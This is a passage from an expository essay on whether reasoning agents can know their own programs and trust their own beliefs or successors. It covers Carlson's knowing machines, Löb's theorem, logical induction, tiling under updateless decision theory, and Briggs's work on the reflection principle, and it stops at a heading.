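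The intervals have length ε₀, an infinite ordinal, and the proof uses induction up to ε₀ · ω. Alexander gives an elementary proof of a weaker result that uses induction only up to ω · ω, a much smaller ordinal. His version does not require the machine to know in full generality that its knowledge is closed under logic, and it drops the axiom that a machine that knows φ also knows that it knows φ. The machine still knows that it is truthful, the part that had required Carlson's heavier methods.

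Carlson's machine can apply some of Reinhardt's reasoning to itself. Let φ(x) be "program x never outputs the number x". The machine knows that some program p outputs exactly the numbers x for which the machine knows φ(x). If p output its own number, the machine would know that p never does so, which is impossible because everything the machine knows is true. So p never outputs its own number, and the machine does not know this about p, because if it did, p would output its own number. The machine can follow this reasoning, so it knows that there is a truth it will never know, but it cannot identify p.

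The theorem also shows that such a machine can avoid the omega-inconsistency Lucas alleged. Carlson's axioms are all true of the ordinary natural numbers, with K interpreted as what follows from the axioms, and no omega-inconsistent theory can be true of those numbers. The machine knows that it has some program, but it cannot rule out every candidate, because ruling out its actual program would require knowing something false. Benacerraf's position is therefore coherent for a machine of this kind, whether or not people are machines.

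### A machine that knows its program

Building a machine that knows its own program involves a circularity. The program should list everything that follows from certain axioms, one of which has to name the program. That axiom cannot be written until the program is finished, but finishing the program requires having all the axioms.

Alexander solves this with Kleene's recursion theorem. Suppose that there is a mechanical procedure f that takes the number of any program and returns the number of another. The theorem guarantees that, for some e, programs e and f(e) produce the same output. The construction then has four steps:

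1. For each number n, write down a set of axioms. They include arithmetic, the properties of a knowing machine other than factivity, and the statement that K(φ) is true exactly when program n outputs φ. They also state that the machine knows this about itself.
2. Let f(n) be a program that lists everything that follows from the axioms for n. For most values of n, programs n and f(n) have different outputs, so the axioms describe the wrong program.
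3. By the recursion theorem, there is an e for which programs e and f(e) have the same output. Program e therefore lists exactly what follows from axioms that correctly describe program e.
4. Let K(φ) mean that program e outputs φ. One can check that each axiom is true, so everything that follows from the axioms is true as well.

The result is a factive machine that knows its exact program. We establish its factivity in the fourth step, by an argument about the machine. Factivity is not among the machine's axioms, and by Reinhardt's theorem the machine cannot know it for every φ.

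The machine can still know some instances of factivity. If it knows that 7 is prime, then by logic it also knows "if I know that 7 is prime, then 7 is prime". This doesn't help it decide whether to trust an answer it does not yet have. Aldini, Fano and Graziani, in *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, describe another special case. They take φ(x) to be the statement that program x returns 1 when given its own number, and let x be the number of the machine's own program. They argue that the machine knows both its program and that its knowledge is factive for this φ and this input. Even if the derivation is right, it covers only one statement, and Reinhardt's contradiction needs factivity for a different one, G.

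### Machines that know about each other

An agent that plans to build a successor needs to know about its successor's program as well as its own. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) studies infinite families of machines that know things about one another. The machines are in a well-founded order, meaning one with no infinite descending sequence.

For example, such a family could include three machines, with Ann at the bottom, Ben in the middle and Cleo at the top. In one arrangement, each machine knows the exact programs of all three, including its own. Cleo also knows that Ann and Ben are truthful, and Ben knows that Ann is, but no machine knows that it is truthful itself. In another arrangement, each machine knows that it is truthful and that it has some program. Cleo also knows the exact programs of Ann and Ben and that both are truthful, but does not know its own program.

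In both arrangements, Cleo knows both things about Ben that she cannot know about herself, but Ben does not know that Cleo is truthful. This is much like the descending pattern in which an agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆.

Alexander also shows that whether the order has to be well-founded depends partly on how much other mathematics the machines know. If they know some elementary facts about computable ordinals, neither arrangement is possible in an order with an infinite descending sequence. Without that knowledge, both arrangements are possible in some such orders, though his proof is indirect and does not produce an example.

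### Trouble without a known program

Carlson's machine avoids contradiction by not knowing its program. In the 2025 blog post *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that an agent that doesn't know its program may still run into trouble when it reasons about its own knowledge.

Schwarz starts with a sentence G that arithmetic proves equivalent to "I do not know G". If I know G, then G is true, so I do not know it. Therefore I do not know G, which means G is true. I have derived G from arithmetic and the assumption that whatever I know is true. I seem to know both, so I should know G, but I have just proved that I do not. The derivation resembles Reinhardt's, except that it does not require anyone to know a program.

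The difference comes from how K is defined. In Carlson's and Alexander's machines, K is an operator that attaches to a sentence, as "not" does, while Schwarz's K is a predicate that applies to the number encoding a sentence. Gödel's method of self-reference works on predicates of numbers, so it produces "I do not know this sentence" directly. With an operator, the machine first has to know its own program, because "program e outputs G" is a statement about numbers that can stand in for K(G).

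Benacerraf had run into the same problem. In an appendix to his 1967 paper, he derived a contradiction from the principle that whatever he could prove was true, and he admitted that the contradiction cast serious doubt on his own reconstruction of Lucas's argument.

People seem able to treat knowledge as a predicate, since a woman can point to a sentence on a page and ask whether she knows it. If an agent can do this in general, then it cannot safely know that all its knowledge is true, even if it does not know its own program. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (Alexander, 2012) describes one way to avoid this problem, which is to distinguish axioms that the agent itself trusts from axioms that are true of the agent but that it may not know. With knowledge as a predicate, the agent can consistently know arithmetic, know that its knowledge is closed under logic, and know that it knows whatever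 it knows, provided that factivity, the axiom that everything it knows is true, is only true of it and not among the axioms it trusts. It therefore gives up the same knowledge as the machine that knows its own program.

A commenter on Schwarz's post suspected that the paradox comes from truth rather than knowledge. If one replaces "I know this sentence" with "this sentence is true and the sky is blue", nearly the same argument proves that the sky is not blue. Schwarz agreed that a paradox about knowledge is not very surprising, since knowledge entails truth. He was interested in a version about belief partly for this reason, since beliefs can be false.

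In that version, Schwarz considers everything that follows in arithmetic from the sentences he believes. If a program could list his beliefs, and they are consistent with arithmetic, then Löb's theorem applies to this collection, so the collection cannot contain the arithmetical sentence stating that no contradiction follows from his beliefs. He then argues that the program is unnecessary as long as, whenever he believes something, he also believes that he believes it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* likewise derives Löb's theorem from this kind of self-awareness in several standard logics of belief. Schwarz concludes that if he is aware of what he believes, he cannot consistently believe that his beliefs are consistent.

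The commenter found a gap in this step. Suppose that someone's only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0, and that she also believes, in ordinary words, that her mathematical beliefs are consistent. This second belief is not a sentence of arithmetic, so she can hold it without believing the long formula about code numbers that Schwarz's argument rules out. The commenter doubted that he believed any such formula himself. With finitely many beliefs, the obvious way to write the formula would be to list the code number of each belief. The formula's own code number would then be larger than any on the list, so the formula could not be one of the listed beliefs.

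Schwarz conceded the gap but still suspected a real paradox, since it seemed odd that the formula could not even follow from his beliefs. As it stands, the argument limits what an agent can believe in the language of arithmetic, but it does not show that a person aware of her beliefs cannot consistently trust them.

### What the trade-off means for changing oneself

None of these theorems is about a machine that edits itself, so applying them to self-modification requires interpretation. Suppose engineers offer to replace one line of code in Carlson's machine. The machine knows that its present conclusions are true, but it does not know what the line contains or contributes, so it cannot derive how the edit would affect its beliefs. Its knowledge of its own truthfulness applies only to its current program.

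If the engineers show the machine a printout of its code, it can study the printout like any other program. It might prove that the edited version would output everything the printed version does and more. But it cannot become certain that the printout is its own program while remaining certain that everything it knows is true.

Alexander's machine knows which program it runs, so it can reason about the edit directly. For example, it might prove that the new line leaves every current output unchanged and adds a thousand new ones. It cannot conclude in general that the new outputs would be true, because it cannot conclude this even about its current outputs. An engineer who has followed the proof that the current program is factive knows more about the program's reliability than the machine does, although both know the same code.

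The woman is more like Carlson's machine, since she trusts many of her beliefs without knowing how she forms them. But Carlson's machine has its own truthfulness as an axiom, rather than inferring it from past successes. The theorem shows that a machine can hold this axiom consistently if it does not know its own program. It gives the woman no reason to think her beliefs are true, and some of them surely are not.

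She also lacks the certainty and logical powers that the theorem assumes of a knowing machine, which is certain of everything it knows and knows everything that follows from what it knows. She may know all the premises of a long argument and never reach the conclusion, so line 6 of Reinhardt's proof does not automatically apply to her.

Having good evidence about one's program is different from knowing it with certainty. Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, stated the conclusion narrowly. If an idealised version of him is program e, he cannot prove with mathematical certainty that he is program e, but he might still have very good inductive evidence for it.

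Shapiro noted that Gödel had made essentially the same point in a 1951 lecture. Aldini and colleagues quote the passage, in which Gödel allows that a finite rule might produce every mathematical axiom that people find evident. People could recognise that these axioms were true one at a time, but they could know that all of them were true only with "empirical certainty", based on enough cases. In a 1972 remark, Gödel allowed that someone might even discover by experience a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition, without being able to prove the equivalence.

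Carlson's machine could gather this sort of evidence about the engineers' printout by running the printed program and comparing a million of the program's outputs with the machine's own conclusions. If they all agreed, the machine would have good reason to expect an edit to affect its own beliefs roughly as it affects the printed program's outputs. It would not know this, because a program that differed from its own only in rare cases could pass the same test.

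## Agents with probabilities about their own reasoning

Carlson's machine can gather strong evidence that a printout shows its own program, but it cannot express how strong that evidence is, because it either knows a sentence or does not. An agent with probabilities could assign the claim a probability of 99.9%. A little uncertainty helps with the Löbian obstacle by letting an agent hold consistent beliefs about its own beliefs and trust its later beliefs in a limited sense, though it helps less when the agent is about to modify itself.

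### Certainty to within a margin

Suppose that an agent gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ), and that some of these sentences are about the agent's own probabilities. It cannot know all of those probabilities exactly. Gödel's method of self-reference produces a sentence G that is true exactly when P(G) is below 1/2. If the agent is certain of the exact value of P(G), there are two cases:

- The value is below 1/2. The agent is certain of this, so it is certain that G is true. But then P(G) is 1.
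- The value is 1/2 or more. The agent is certain of this, so it is certain that G is false. But then P(G) is 0.

Both cases contradict themselves. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a slightly weaker demand that an agent can meet. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

An agent that gives φ a probability of 0.7 is then certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but not necessarily that it is exactly 0.7.

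P(G) still cannot be below 1/2, because the agent would then be certain that it was below 1/2 and therefore certain of G. It cannot be above 1/2 either, because the agent would then be certain that G was false. But P(G) can be exactly 1/2, because every interval that the rule covers then extends to both sides of 1/2. The agent can be certain that P(G) is within a millionth of 1/2 and still give even odds that it is below 1/2, which is the probability G should have.

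The four researchers proved that some assignment of probabilities meets this demand for all sentences while obeying the ordinary laws of probability. Their proof matches each candidate assignment with the set of assignments that would describe it correctly to within any margin of error, however small. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one assignment belongs to its own set, and so describes itself correctly. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a consistent formal language with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences.

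The margin also interferes with the proof of Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. One can see why by replacing "T proves φ" in the proof with "the agent gives φ at least 90%". The proof needs the agent to accept the second half of an implication whenever it accepts the implication and the first half. But an agent can consistently give 90% to an implication, 90% to its first half and only 80% to its second half. This step works if the threshold is 100%, but then another step fails. The proof also requires that whatever is provable is provably provable, which here means that an agent that gives φ a probability of 1 must be certain that it does so. Such an agent is certain that its probability for φ is above 0.999, above 0.9999 and so on, but it may not be certain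 that the probability is 1.

The valve controller cannot yet use this result to decide whether to hand over to a faster successor. The proof shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists but gives no way to compute it. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a LessWrong post about the result, presented it as a new approach to the problem, based on a preliminary report. A controller can also know exactly what it believes and still be wrong, for example if it assigns 99% probability to the false claim that a valve is shut. To approve its successor, it needs some reason to think that the successor's beliefs about valves will mostly be true.

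Attempts to add that reason run into the procrastination paradox, in which each later self leaves the button for the next one to press. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announces Fallenstein and Soares's work on the paradox, also mentions Fallenstein's short report "Procrastination in probabilistic logic".

### How a logical inductor sets its probabilities

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent whose probabilities a computer can calculate. The paper focuses on questions about unknown outputs, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even.

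Ordinary probability theory does not allow an agent to be uncertain about what follows logically from what it already knows. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Any true statement about a digit of π follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

A logical inductor publishes a finite list of probabilities for logical sentences every day, while a separate, slower process proves theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Traders, which are simple programs, buy and sell shares based on these prices. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to work out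 the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose the inductor kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for larger and larger n. A trader could sell one such share every day. About nine in ten would turn out worthless, and the trader's profits would grow without limit. The inductor's price therefore has to move towards 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better.

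The algorithm finds such prices in three steps each day:

1. It scales down each trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than a fixed budget, whatever the answers to the questions that the proofs have not yet settled.
2. It combines the traders into one trading firm, built so that the firm would make unlimited profits if any single trader could.
3. It searches for prices at which the firm's orders on day n can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, again whatever the answers turn out to be.

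A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and a brute-force search will find them. The firm's gains over all days then total at most a dollar, so no efficient trader can make unlimited profits.

### What a logical inductor learns about itself

Because the inductor is a program, "the price of φ on day n is above 70 cents" is a statement about what a program outputs, and traders can bet on it too. This leads to the introspection theorem. Take any series of sentences φ₁, φ₂ and so on that a program can generate efficiently, with lower and upper bounds aₙ and bₙ that can be calculated efficiently from the prices. For any efficiently computed series of margins δₙ that shrinks to zero, there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that:

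if aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ(aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ) > 1 − εₙ

If the price is outside the bounds by more than δₙ, the inductor assigns a probability below εₙ to the claim that it is inside. The inductor therefore comes to recognize, with near certainty, which patterns in its own prices are true and which are false. It may be wrong when the price is very close to a bound, and the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular day.

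The sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents" shows why the margin is needed. Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 50 cents, because the share would pay a dollar, and sell if it were clearly above, because the share would pay nothing. Over time, the price therefore settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. The probability is the same as for G, but here an algorithm approaches it.

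The inductor also learns to make its present prices agree with the ones it expects later. If f(n) is some day after n, and Eₙ is the average the inductor expects on day n, then:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pf(n)(φₙ))

Suppose the inductor assigns a 25% probability to next month's price for a conjecture being 90 cents and a 75% probability to its being 10 cents. Once it has learned how such prices behave, its price today will be about 30 cents. This closely resembles the reflection principle in epistemology, according to which a person's present credence should match the credence she expects to hold later.

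Garrabrant and colleagues call a stronger result self-trust. Roughly, it is:

Eₙₒw(φ | Pₗₐₜₑᵣ(φ) > p) ≳ p

The symbol ≳ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that disappears over time. If the inductor now gives a conjecture a probability of 30%, its probability conditional on later giving the conjecture more than 95% is still at least about 95%. It treats its later confidence as a sign that it will have found good reasons.

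The exact theorem avoids a sharp cut-off at p:

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Ind(Pf(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Ind(Pf(n)(φₙ) > pₙ))

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 when the later price is pₙ or less, and rises gradually to 1 over a narrow range above pₙ. Dividing both sides by the expected value of Ind gives the rough version.

The theorem uses a gradual rise instead of a sharp cut-off because of sentences like "my later probability for this sentence will be below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor should give it almost no probability on that condition. A sharp cut-off would require it to give at least 50%. The gradual rise lets the inductor disagree with its later self about such paradoxes while trusting it about ordinary questions.

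Self-trust gives the inductor something like the premise that the valve controller could not prove. The inductor expects its later beliefs to be well founded, though it has no proof that they will be. It treats the consistency of arithmetic similarly. Given any particular computable scheme for finding a contradiction, it learns to expect the scheme to fail, even if the searches become enormously long. But its probability that arithmetic is consistent stays below 1, even in the limit.

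However, the later self in the theorem is the same program running on a later day. If engineers rewrite the step that sets the budgets, the theorem no longer covers the resulting beliefs. The theorem also gives no useful date by which the inductor will be trustworthy, and Demski and colleagues point out that the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The inductor also only forms beliefs, so another part of the agent would have to choose what to do.

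The inductor also has a known rule whose output is unknown. Garrabrant and colleagues specify its program completely, and sentences about its prices refer to that program. It learns about its own beliefs much as it learns about the digits of π, by finding patterns in the output of a known computation. By the introspection theorem, its probabilities track the truth of sentences about its own prices. The juror could not write down such a sentence about her own beliefs, because she has no known computation for it to refer to.

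### Why an agent might leave its later choices alone

Demski and colleagues study whether agents that maximise expected utility would want to rewrite themselves, a question that a theory of belief does not settle. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. In its first version, UDT 1.0, an agent that makes an observation chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand:

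π(o) = the action a that maximises E(u | π(o) = a)

Here π(o) is the agent's response to observation o, u is its utility, and E is the expectation under the probabilities the agent had before observing anything. A later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the responses to all observations at once. An easy proof shows that such an agent gains nothing by modifying itself if only its outward behaviour matters. But Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has already settled every later choice does not have to trust its later self.

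UDT 1.0 leaves later choices open. Suppose that a water controller acts in the morning and again in the evening. In the morning it could also rewire itself so that it will close the inlet in the evening, whatever it would otherwise have chosen. Demski and colleagues show that it has no strict preference for rewiring under five assumptions:

- Each modification changes the response to only one observation and cannot force another modification.
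- Rewiring has the same expected utility as an outwardly identical action followed by the same evening choice without rewiring.
- The controller is certain that its evening choice will come from the UDT 1.0 rule, though it may not know what the choice will be.
- It expects an evening self that picks its part of the best combination of morning and evening actions to do at least as well as that combination.
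- It is certain that the evening action that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination.

The proof compares rewiring with leaving the evening choice open. By the second assumption, rewiring is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary morning action (one without rewiring) and an evening action. The controller expects to do at least that well if its evening self picks the evening action in that combination. By the last assumption, its evening self would choose that action without being rewired, and the controller is certain that it will. The controller can therefore expect as much from an ordinary morning action as from rewiring.

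Rewiring itself can be worthwhile for an agent that doesn't coordinate its choices. Demski and colleagues give the example of an agent that presses a red or a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and then chooses again after learning that this is the second try. Pressing green twice earns $10, red twice earns $5, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent expects its other choice to be red, it does better to press red, and it may end up with $5. Such an agent has a reason to force one of its choices to be green.

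The assumption about the best combination is the hardest to accept. It requires the controller to know, or overestimate, how good its evening action will be, though not which action it will take. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They say the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle, which holds that a parent should not have to predict its child's every action. They also describe their results as mathematical sketches.

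### When the agent misjudges its later choices

*Understanding Trust* is the paper cited as "DHR25" in *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an informal working document that tries to weaken this assumption. The document lets the agent underestimate the result of its later choice by up to ε. The conclusion then becomes:

E(u | self-modify) ≤ E(u | best action without self-modification) + ε

Suppose the best combination of morning and evening actions is worth 80, but the controller expects only 77 if it leaves the evening choice to itself. Rewiring can then look better by at most 3. The error doesn't grow because the proof uses the weakened assumption only once and the later steps are exact equalities.

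The conclusion applies to all the modifications the controller could make, so ε must be at least as large as the largest error among them. If there are a thousand possible modifications, the controller might underestimate its unmodified self by 1 for 999 of them and by 20 for the other. A controller looking for the best option is likely to favor the modification with the error of 20, because rewiring appears to gain most there. A small average error is therefore not enough. If the errors have no upper limit, the theorem puts no limit on how attractive rewiring may look.

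The error also has to shrink as the agent learns. A controller that always underestimates itself by 3 always has a possible motive to take choices away from its later self, and acting on that motive once may be enough to lose the rule the theorem is about. The document argues that, under further conditions, learning brings the average error over time to zero. It then allows for mistakes about coordination and the decision rule, which add to the first error.

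An average error can go to zero while large errors continue. Suppose the controller makes an error of 20 on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and none on other days. After 1,024 days it has made 11 such errors, and its average error is about 0.2. Such errors may be acceptable for decisions that the controller can reverse the next day, but they are a serious problem for self-modification, because one permanent change on a bad day could outweigh thousands of accurate days.

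In one approach in the document, the agent tries every combination of actions infinitely often, but at a falling rate, so that the reward it loses by experimenting becomes negligible. The average reward for each combination has to stay constant. The agent never has to try an irreversible modification, because it can perform the outwardly identical action and then make the evening choice that the modification would have forced. This substitution works only because the theorem assumes that rewiring has no other effects. The approach also requires many occasions to practise, so according to the document, an agent with a single decision cannot use it.

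The original agent and its successor also share one set of prices in these proofs. According to the document, a central step needs rewriting if the successor has its own logical inductor. Demski has since moved towards this case. He is studying when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress by AI, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS.

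### An agent without a written rule

Some of this carries over to an opaque agent. The woman considering the operation can have sensible beliefs about her own credences without knowing them exactly. She can also have a rough form of self-trust without knowing her update rule. If she learned that in a year she would be 95% sure that a friend had lied to her, she could take this as evidence that the friend had lied. The philosopher Briggs likewise finds that someone who is nearly certain to update properly should come close to obeying the reflection principle.

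But she has no theorem showing that a market will correct her. If an altered memory circuit produced the 95%, it may be much weaker evidence about the friend.

The tiling results are harder for her to use because she does not know which decision rule she follows, and so cannot be certain that her later choices will follow a particular one. The working document would let her replace this certainty with a high probability and add the resulting error. She would then have to estimate the error from her past choices, most of which she made with the old circuit.

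The operation also changes far more than one response. She cannot rehearse it by acting as though she trusted her memories less, since that would leave the circuit unchanged. Even if her careful records show that she usually predicts her own choices well, they only measure her average accuracy on ordinary decisions, and she cannot infer from them the largest mistake she could make about this one.

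The makers of a neural network are better placed to use logical induction than the network itself. Using its weights, they could in principle give a logical inductor sentences about what the network will answer before and after an edit. The inductor would eventually learn any pattern in those answers that an efficient trader could exploit. But it would be observing a known computation from outside, and the network would be no better at predicting itself.

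## Deciding on a change when one does not know how one updates

An opaque agent cannot look up its update rule, but it can assign a probability to each of several rules it might have. It can then estimate how well it would do with and without an edit. To do this, it has to decide how much weight to give beliefs it would hold only because of the edit.

### Trusting beliefs one does not yet have

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that rational agents should treat their future selves as experts. His reflection principle is:

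Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Here Cr₀ is an agent's credence now, Cr₁ is its credence at some later time, and A is any proposition. Someone who is certain that by this evening she will be 70% sure of rain tomorrow should be 70% sure of it now. If she thinks the evening forecast is equally likely to leave her 90% or 50% sure, she should also be 70% sure now, which is the average. Spohn (2023) states a stronger principle, in which the agent supposes that it will have a whole set of later credences, not just a particular credence in A.

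David Christensen's counterexample to the reflection principle is a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a man is certain that he will take LSQ within the hour. The principle implies that he should already be 99% sure that he can fly. But taking the drug is no evidence that he can fly, so he should ignore what he will believe under its influence.

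The same problem arises in more ordinary cases. In William Talbott's example, someone eating spaghetti knows that she will eventually forget this dinner. She will then be only 10% sure that she had spaghetti, because she has it one night in ten. She should not be only 10% sure of it while she is eating it.

Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of these examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind. Van Fraassen generalised his principle to say that an agent's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions it now thinks it may later hold. The man who is certain to take LSQ still violates this weaker principle, because 99% is the only later credence he expects.

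Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, keeps the principle but limits when it applies. The limit depends on conditionalization, the standard Bayesian way to learn. An agent that conditionalizes on B adopts, as its new credence in A, the credence it already had in A on the supposition that B is true. Briggs shows that an agent should obey reflection about A if it meets two conditions for every B that might be the whole of what it learns:

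- Cr₀(Cr₁(A | B) = Cr₀(A | B)) = 1. The agent is certain that it will respond to B as its present credences recommend.
- Cr₀(B | Cr₁(B) = 1) = 1. The agent is certain that B will be true if it comes to accept B as evidence.

The proof also assumes that the agent knows its present conditional credences, that it is certain that conditionalization is the right way to update, and that the possible bodies of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in any situation. Under these assumptions, if a body of evidence would lead the agent to a credence of r in A, the agent's present credence in A conditional on that evidence is already r. The average of these conditional credences is therefore also r.

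The man who expects to take LSQ violates the first condition if he thinks the drug will make him overrate his evidence, and the second if he thinks it will make him hallucinate evidence. In either case, he need not obey reflection.

An agent with the slightest suspicion about its later updating also fails to meet these conditions exactly. For such agents, Briggs adds a correction:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

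Dᵣ is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence that its evidence would support. In an example from Patrick Maher, you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he guessed correctly, so heads is 95% likely. You will be 100% sure, so Dᵣ is 5 percentage points.

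In the earlier example, a vivid memory of an unlikely event makes the woman considering the memory operation 69% sure that it happened, and would make her 43% sure after the operation. Suppose she considers the two ways of weighing the memory equally likely to be correct, and the memory gives no hint about which is. Supposing she will be at 43% after the operation, her credence in the event should now be about 56%, the average of 69% and 43%. Dᵣ is about −13 points, since she expects her later credence to be too low by that much. If she keeps her present circuit, she expects her credence to be too high by the same amount. The correction thus shows that, to make a better choice, she needs evidence about how often her vivid memories are accurate.

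Briggs points out that the corrected formula, like Bayes' theorem, follows from the laws of probability. To use it, an agent must also know how much its possible evidence would support A. The woman can use it only for parts of her thinking that she understands well enough to estimate these numbers.

An agent that knows very little about its faults may still obey reflection. If it thinks it is as likely to overrate its evidence as to underrate it, the expected errors may cancel out, leaving Dᵣ at zero. Briggs calls this a lucky coincidence that reflects a lack of information about how the agent will go wrong. Obeying reflection for this reason is less reassuring, because the agent may expect its later credences to be right on average and still expect each one to be badly wrong.

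### Changing one's standards of evidence

Briggs's own counterexample is closer to a self-modification. An agnostic is thinking of joining a PhD programme at an invented university where all the professors are voluntarists about belief, meaning roughly that they think one can choose what to believe. She expects that the programme would probably make her a theist, with a credence of 90% that God exists. Whether that should affect her present credence depends on how she views the programme:

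- She may think it would ruin her standards of evidence. In that case, it is like LSQ, and reflection does not apply.
- She may think it would teach her to notice a kind of evidence that she is now bad at gathering. Reflection then applies, and on the supposition that she will reach 90%, she should be at 90% now.
- She may think it would do some of each, and she then has to estimate Dᵣ.

She cannot work out from the formula which view is correct. Briggs also excludes a version in which the programme gives her good reasons to question conditionalization, because the argument requires her to be certain that conditionalization is right. This leaves out some of the most important self-modifications, in which an agent changes how it updates because it has come to think another way is better.

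### The argument from certain loss

Van Fraassen's original argument for reflection was a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will give him LSQ tonight. On the supposition that this happens, he is 1% sure that he can fly. A bookmaker can then offer him three deals:

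1. Today, the man sells the bookmaker a ticket for 1 cent. It pays $1 if the man can fly, but the sale takes effect only if he gets the drug.
2. Today, they make an even bet of 49 cents, in which the man bets that he will get the drug.
3. Tomorrow, if he has taken the drug, the man buys an identical ticket from the bookmaker for 99 cents.

If the man takes the drug, he loses 98 cents on the tickets and wins 49 cents on the side bet. If he does not, he loses 49 cents on the side bet. He loses 49 cents overall either way, although each deal looked fair to him when he made it.

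Christensen thought the Dutch book against people who violate reflection proved little, because a person's beliefs at different times need not agree any more than the beliefs of two different people. Briggs answers that this goes too far, since nobody could plan or draw conclusions over time without some agreement between earlier and later beliefs. Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both a statement and its negation is incoherent, while someone who only suspects that she has such a pair of beliefs doubts herself, perhaps with good evidence. In Briggs's view, the Dutch book reveals only self-doubt.

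*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) attacks the argument differently, by rejecting its assumptions that the agent is infallible in certain ways. Without those assumptions, an agent that violates reflection but conditionalizes faces no sure loss, while an agent that updates by any rule other than conditionalization still does. If this is correct, an agent is exposed to a sure loss if it updates badly, but not if it merely suspects that it will.

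An agent considering an edit may reasonably expect its edited self to be confident of things it now has no reason to believe. The agent can decline the edit for that reason, or arrange beforehand for someone else to check the results.

### Keeping a process or replacing it

Suppose an opaque agent has to answer yes-or-no questions. From the record of similar agents, it concludes that its process is either a good one, which is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 60% of the time. It gives each equal probability. An available edit would replace either process with one that is right 80% of the time.

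If the agent keeps its process, its expected accuracy is:

½ × 90% + ½ × 60% = 75%

The edit gives 80%, so the agent should accept it, even though there is an even chance that the edit will make it worse. If the agent could find out which process it had, it would keep the good one and replace the poor one. Before finding out, it could then expect an accuracy of:

½ × 90% + ½ × 80% = 85%

Its ignorance therefore costs it 5 points of expected accuracy. To justify keeping its process without further information, the agent needs a high enough credence p that it has the good one:

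90p + 60(1 − p) > 80

An agent should keep its current process only if p, its credence that the process is good, is above 2/3. An agent with a credence of 60% should therefore replace its process, even though it thinks the process is probably good.

A test can raise or lower p. Suppose the agent answers ten questions and someone with a reliable answer key marks them. The good process is one and a half times as likely as the poor one to give a right answer (90% against 60%), and a quarter as likely to give a wrong one (10% against 40%). Each right answer therefore multiplies the odds that the agent has the good process by 1.5, and each wrong answer divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, the results are:

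| Right answers out of ten | Credence in the good process | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | Keep |
| 9 | 91% | Keep |
| 8 | 62% | Edit |
| 7 | 21% | Edit |

Eight right answers out of ten matches the edited process's average and slightly favours the view that the agent has the good process. The agent should still accept the edit, because the probability that it has the good process, 62%, is below the threshold. If the agent plans to keep its process only after nine or ten right answers, its expected accuracy, calculated before the test, is about 83%, so the test recovers more than half of the 5 points.

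If the process marks its own answers and always passes itself, the agent learns nothing, because it would see a perfect score whichever process it has. The odds stay even, and the agent should accept the edit. Partial leniency also weakens the test. Suppose the process passes all of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. The good process then passes 95% of its answers, and the poor one passes 80%. Nine passes and one failure now leave the agent only 54% sure that it has the good process, compared with 91% under the external answer key. An agent that trusts its own marking would therefore keep its process after a score of nine, when it should accept the edit.

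The test questions have to resemble the ones the agent will face later, since a process that is right 90% of the time about arithmetic may do much worse about people. If the edited process were right only 74% of the time, the agent would do better on average to keep its present one, even without a test. An agent with a poor process may also have used that process to arrive at the even odds and the figure of 80%. An external answer key corrects errors in marking the test but not errors in these estimates.

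### Why free evidence normally helps

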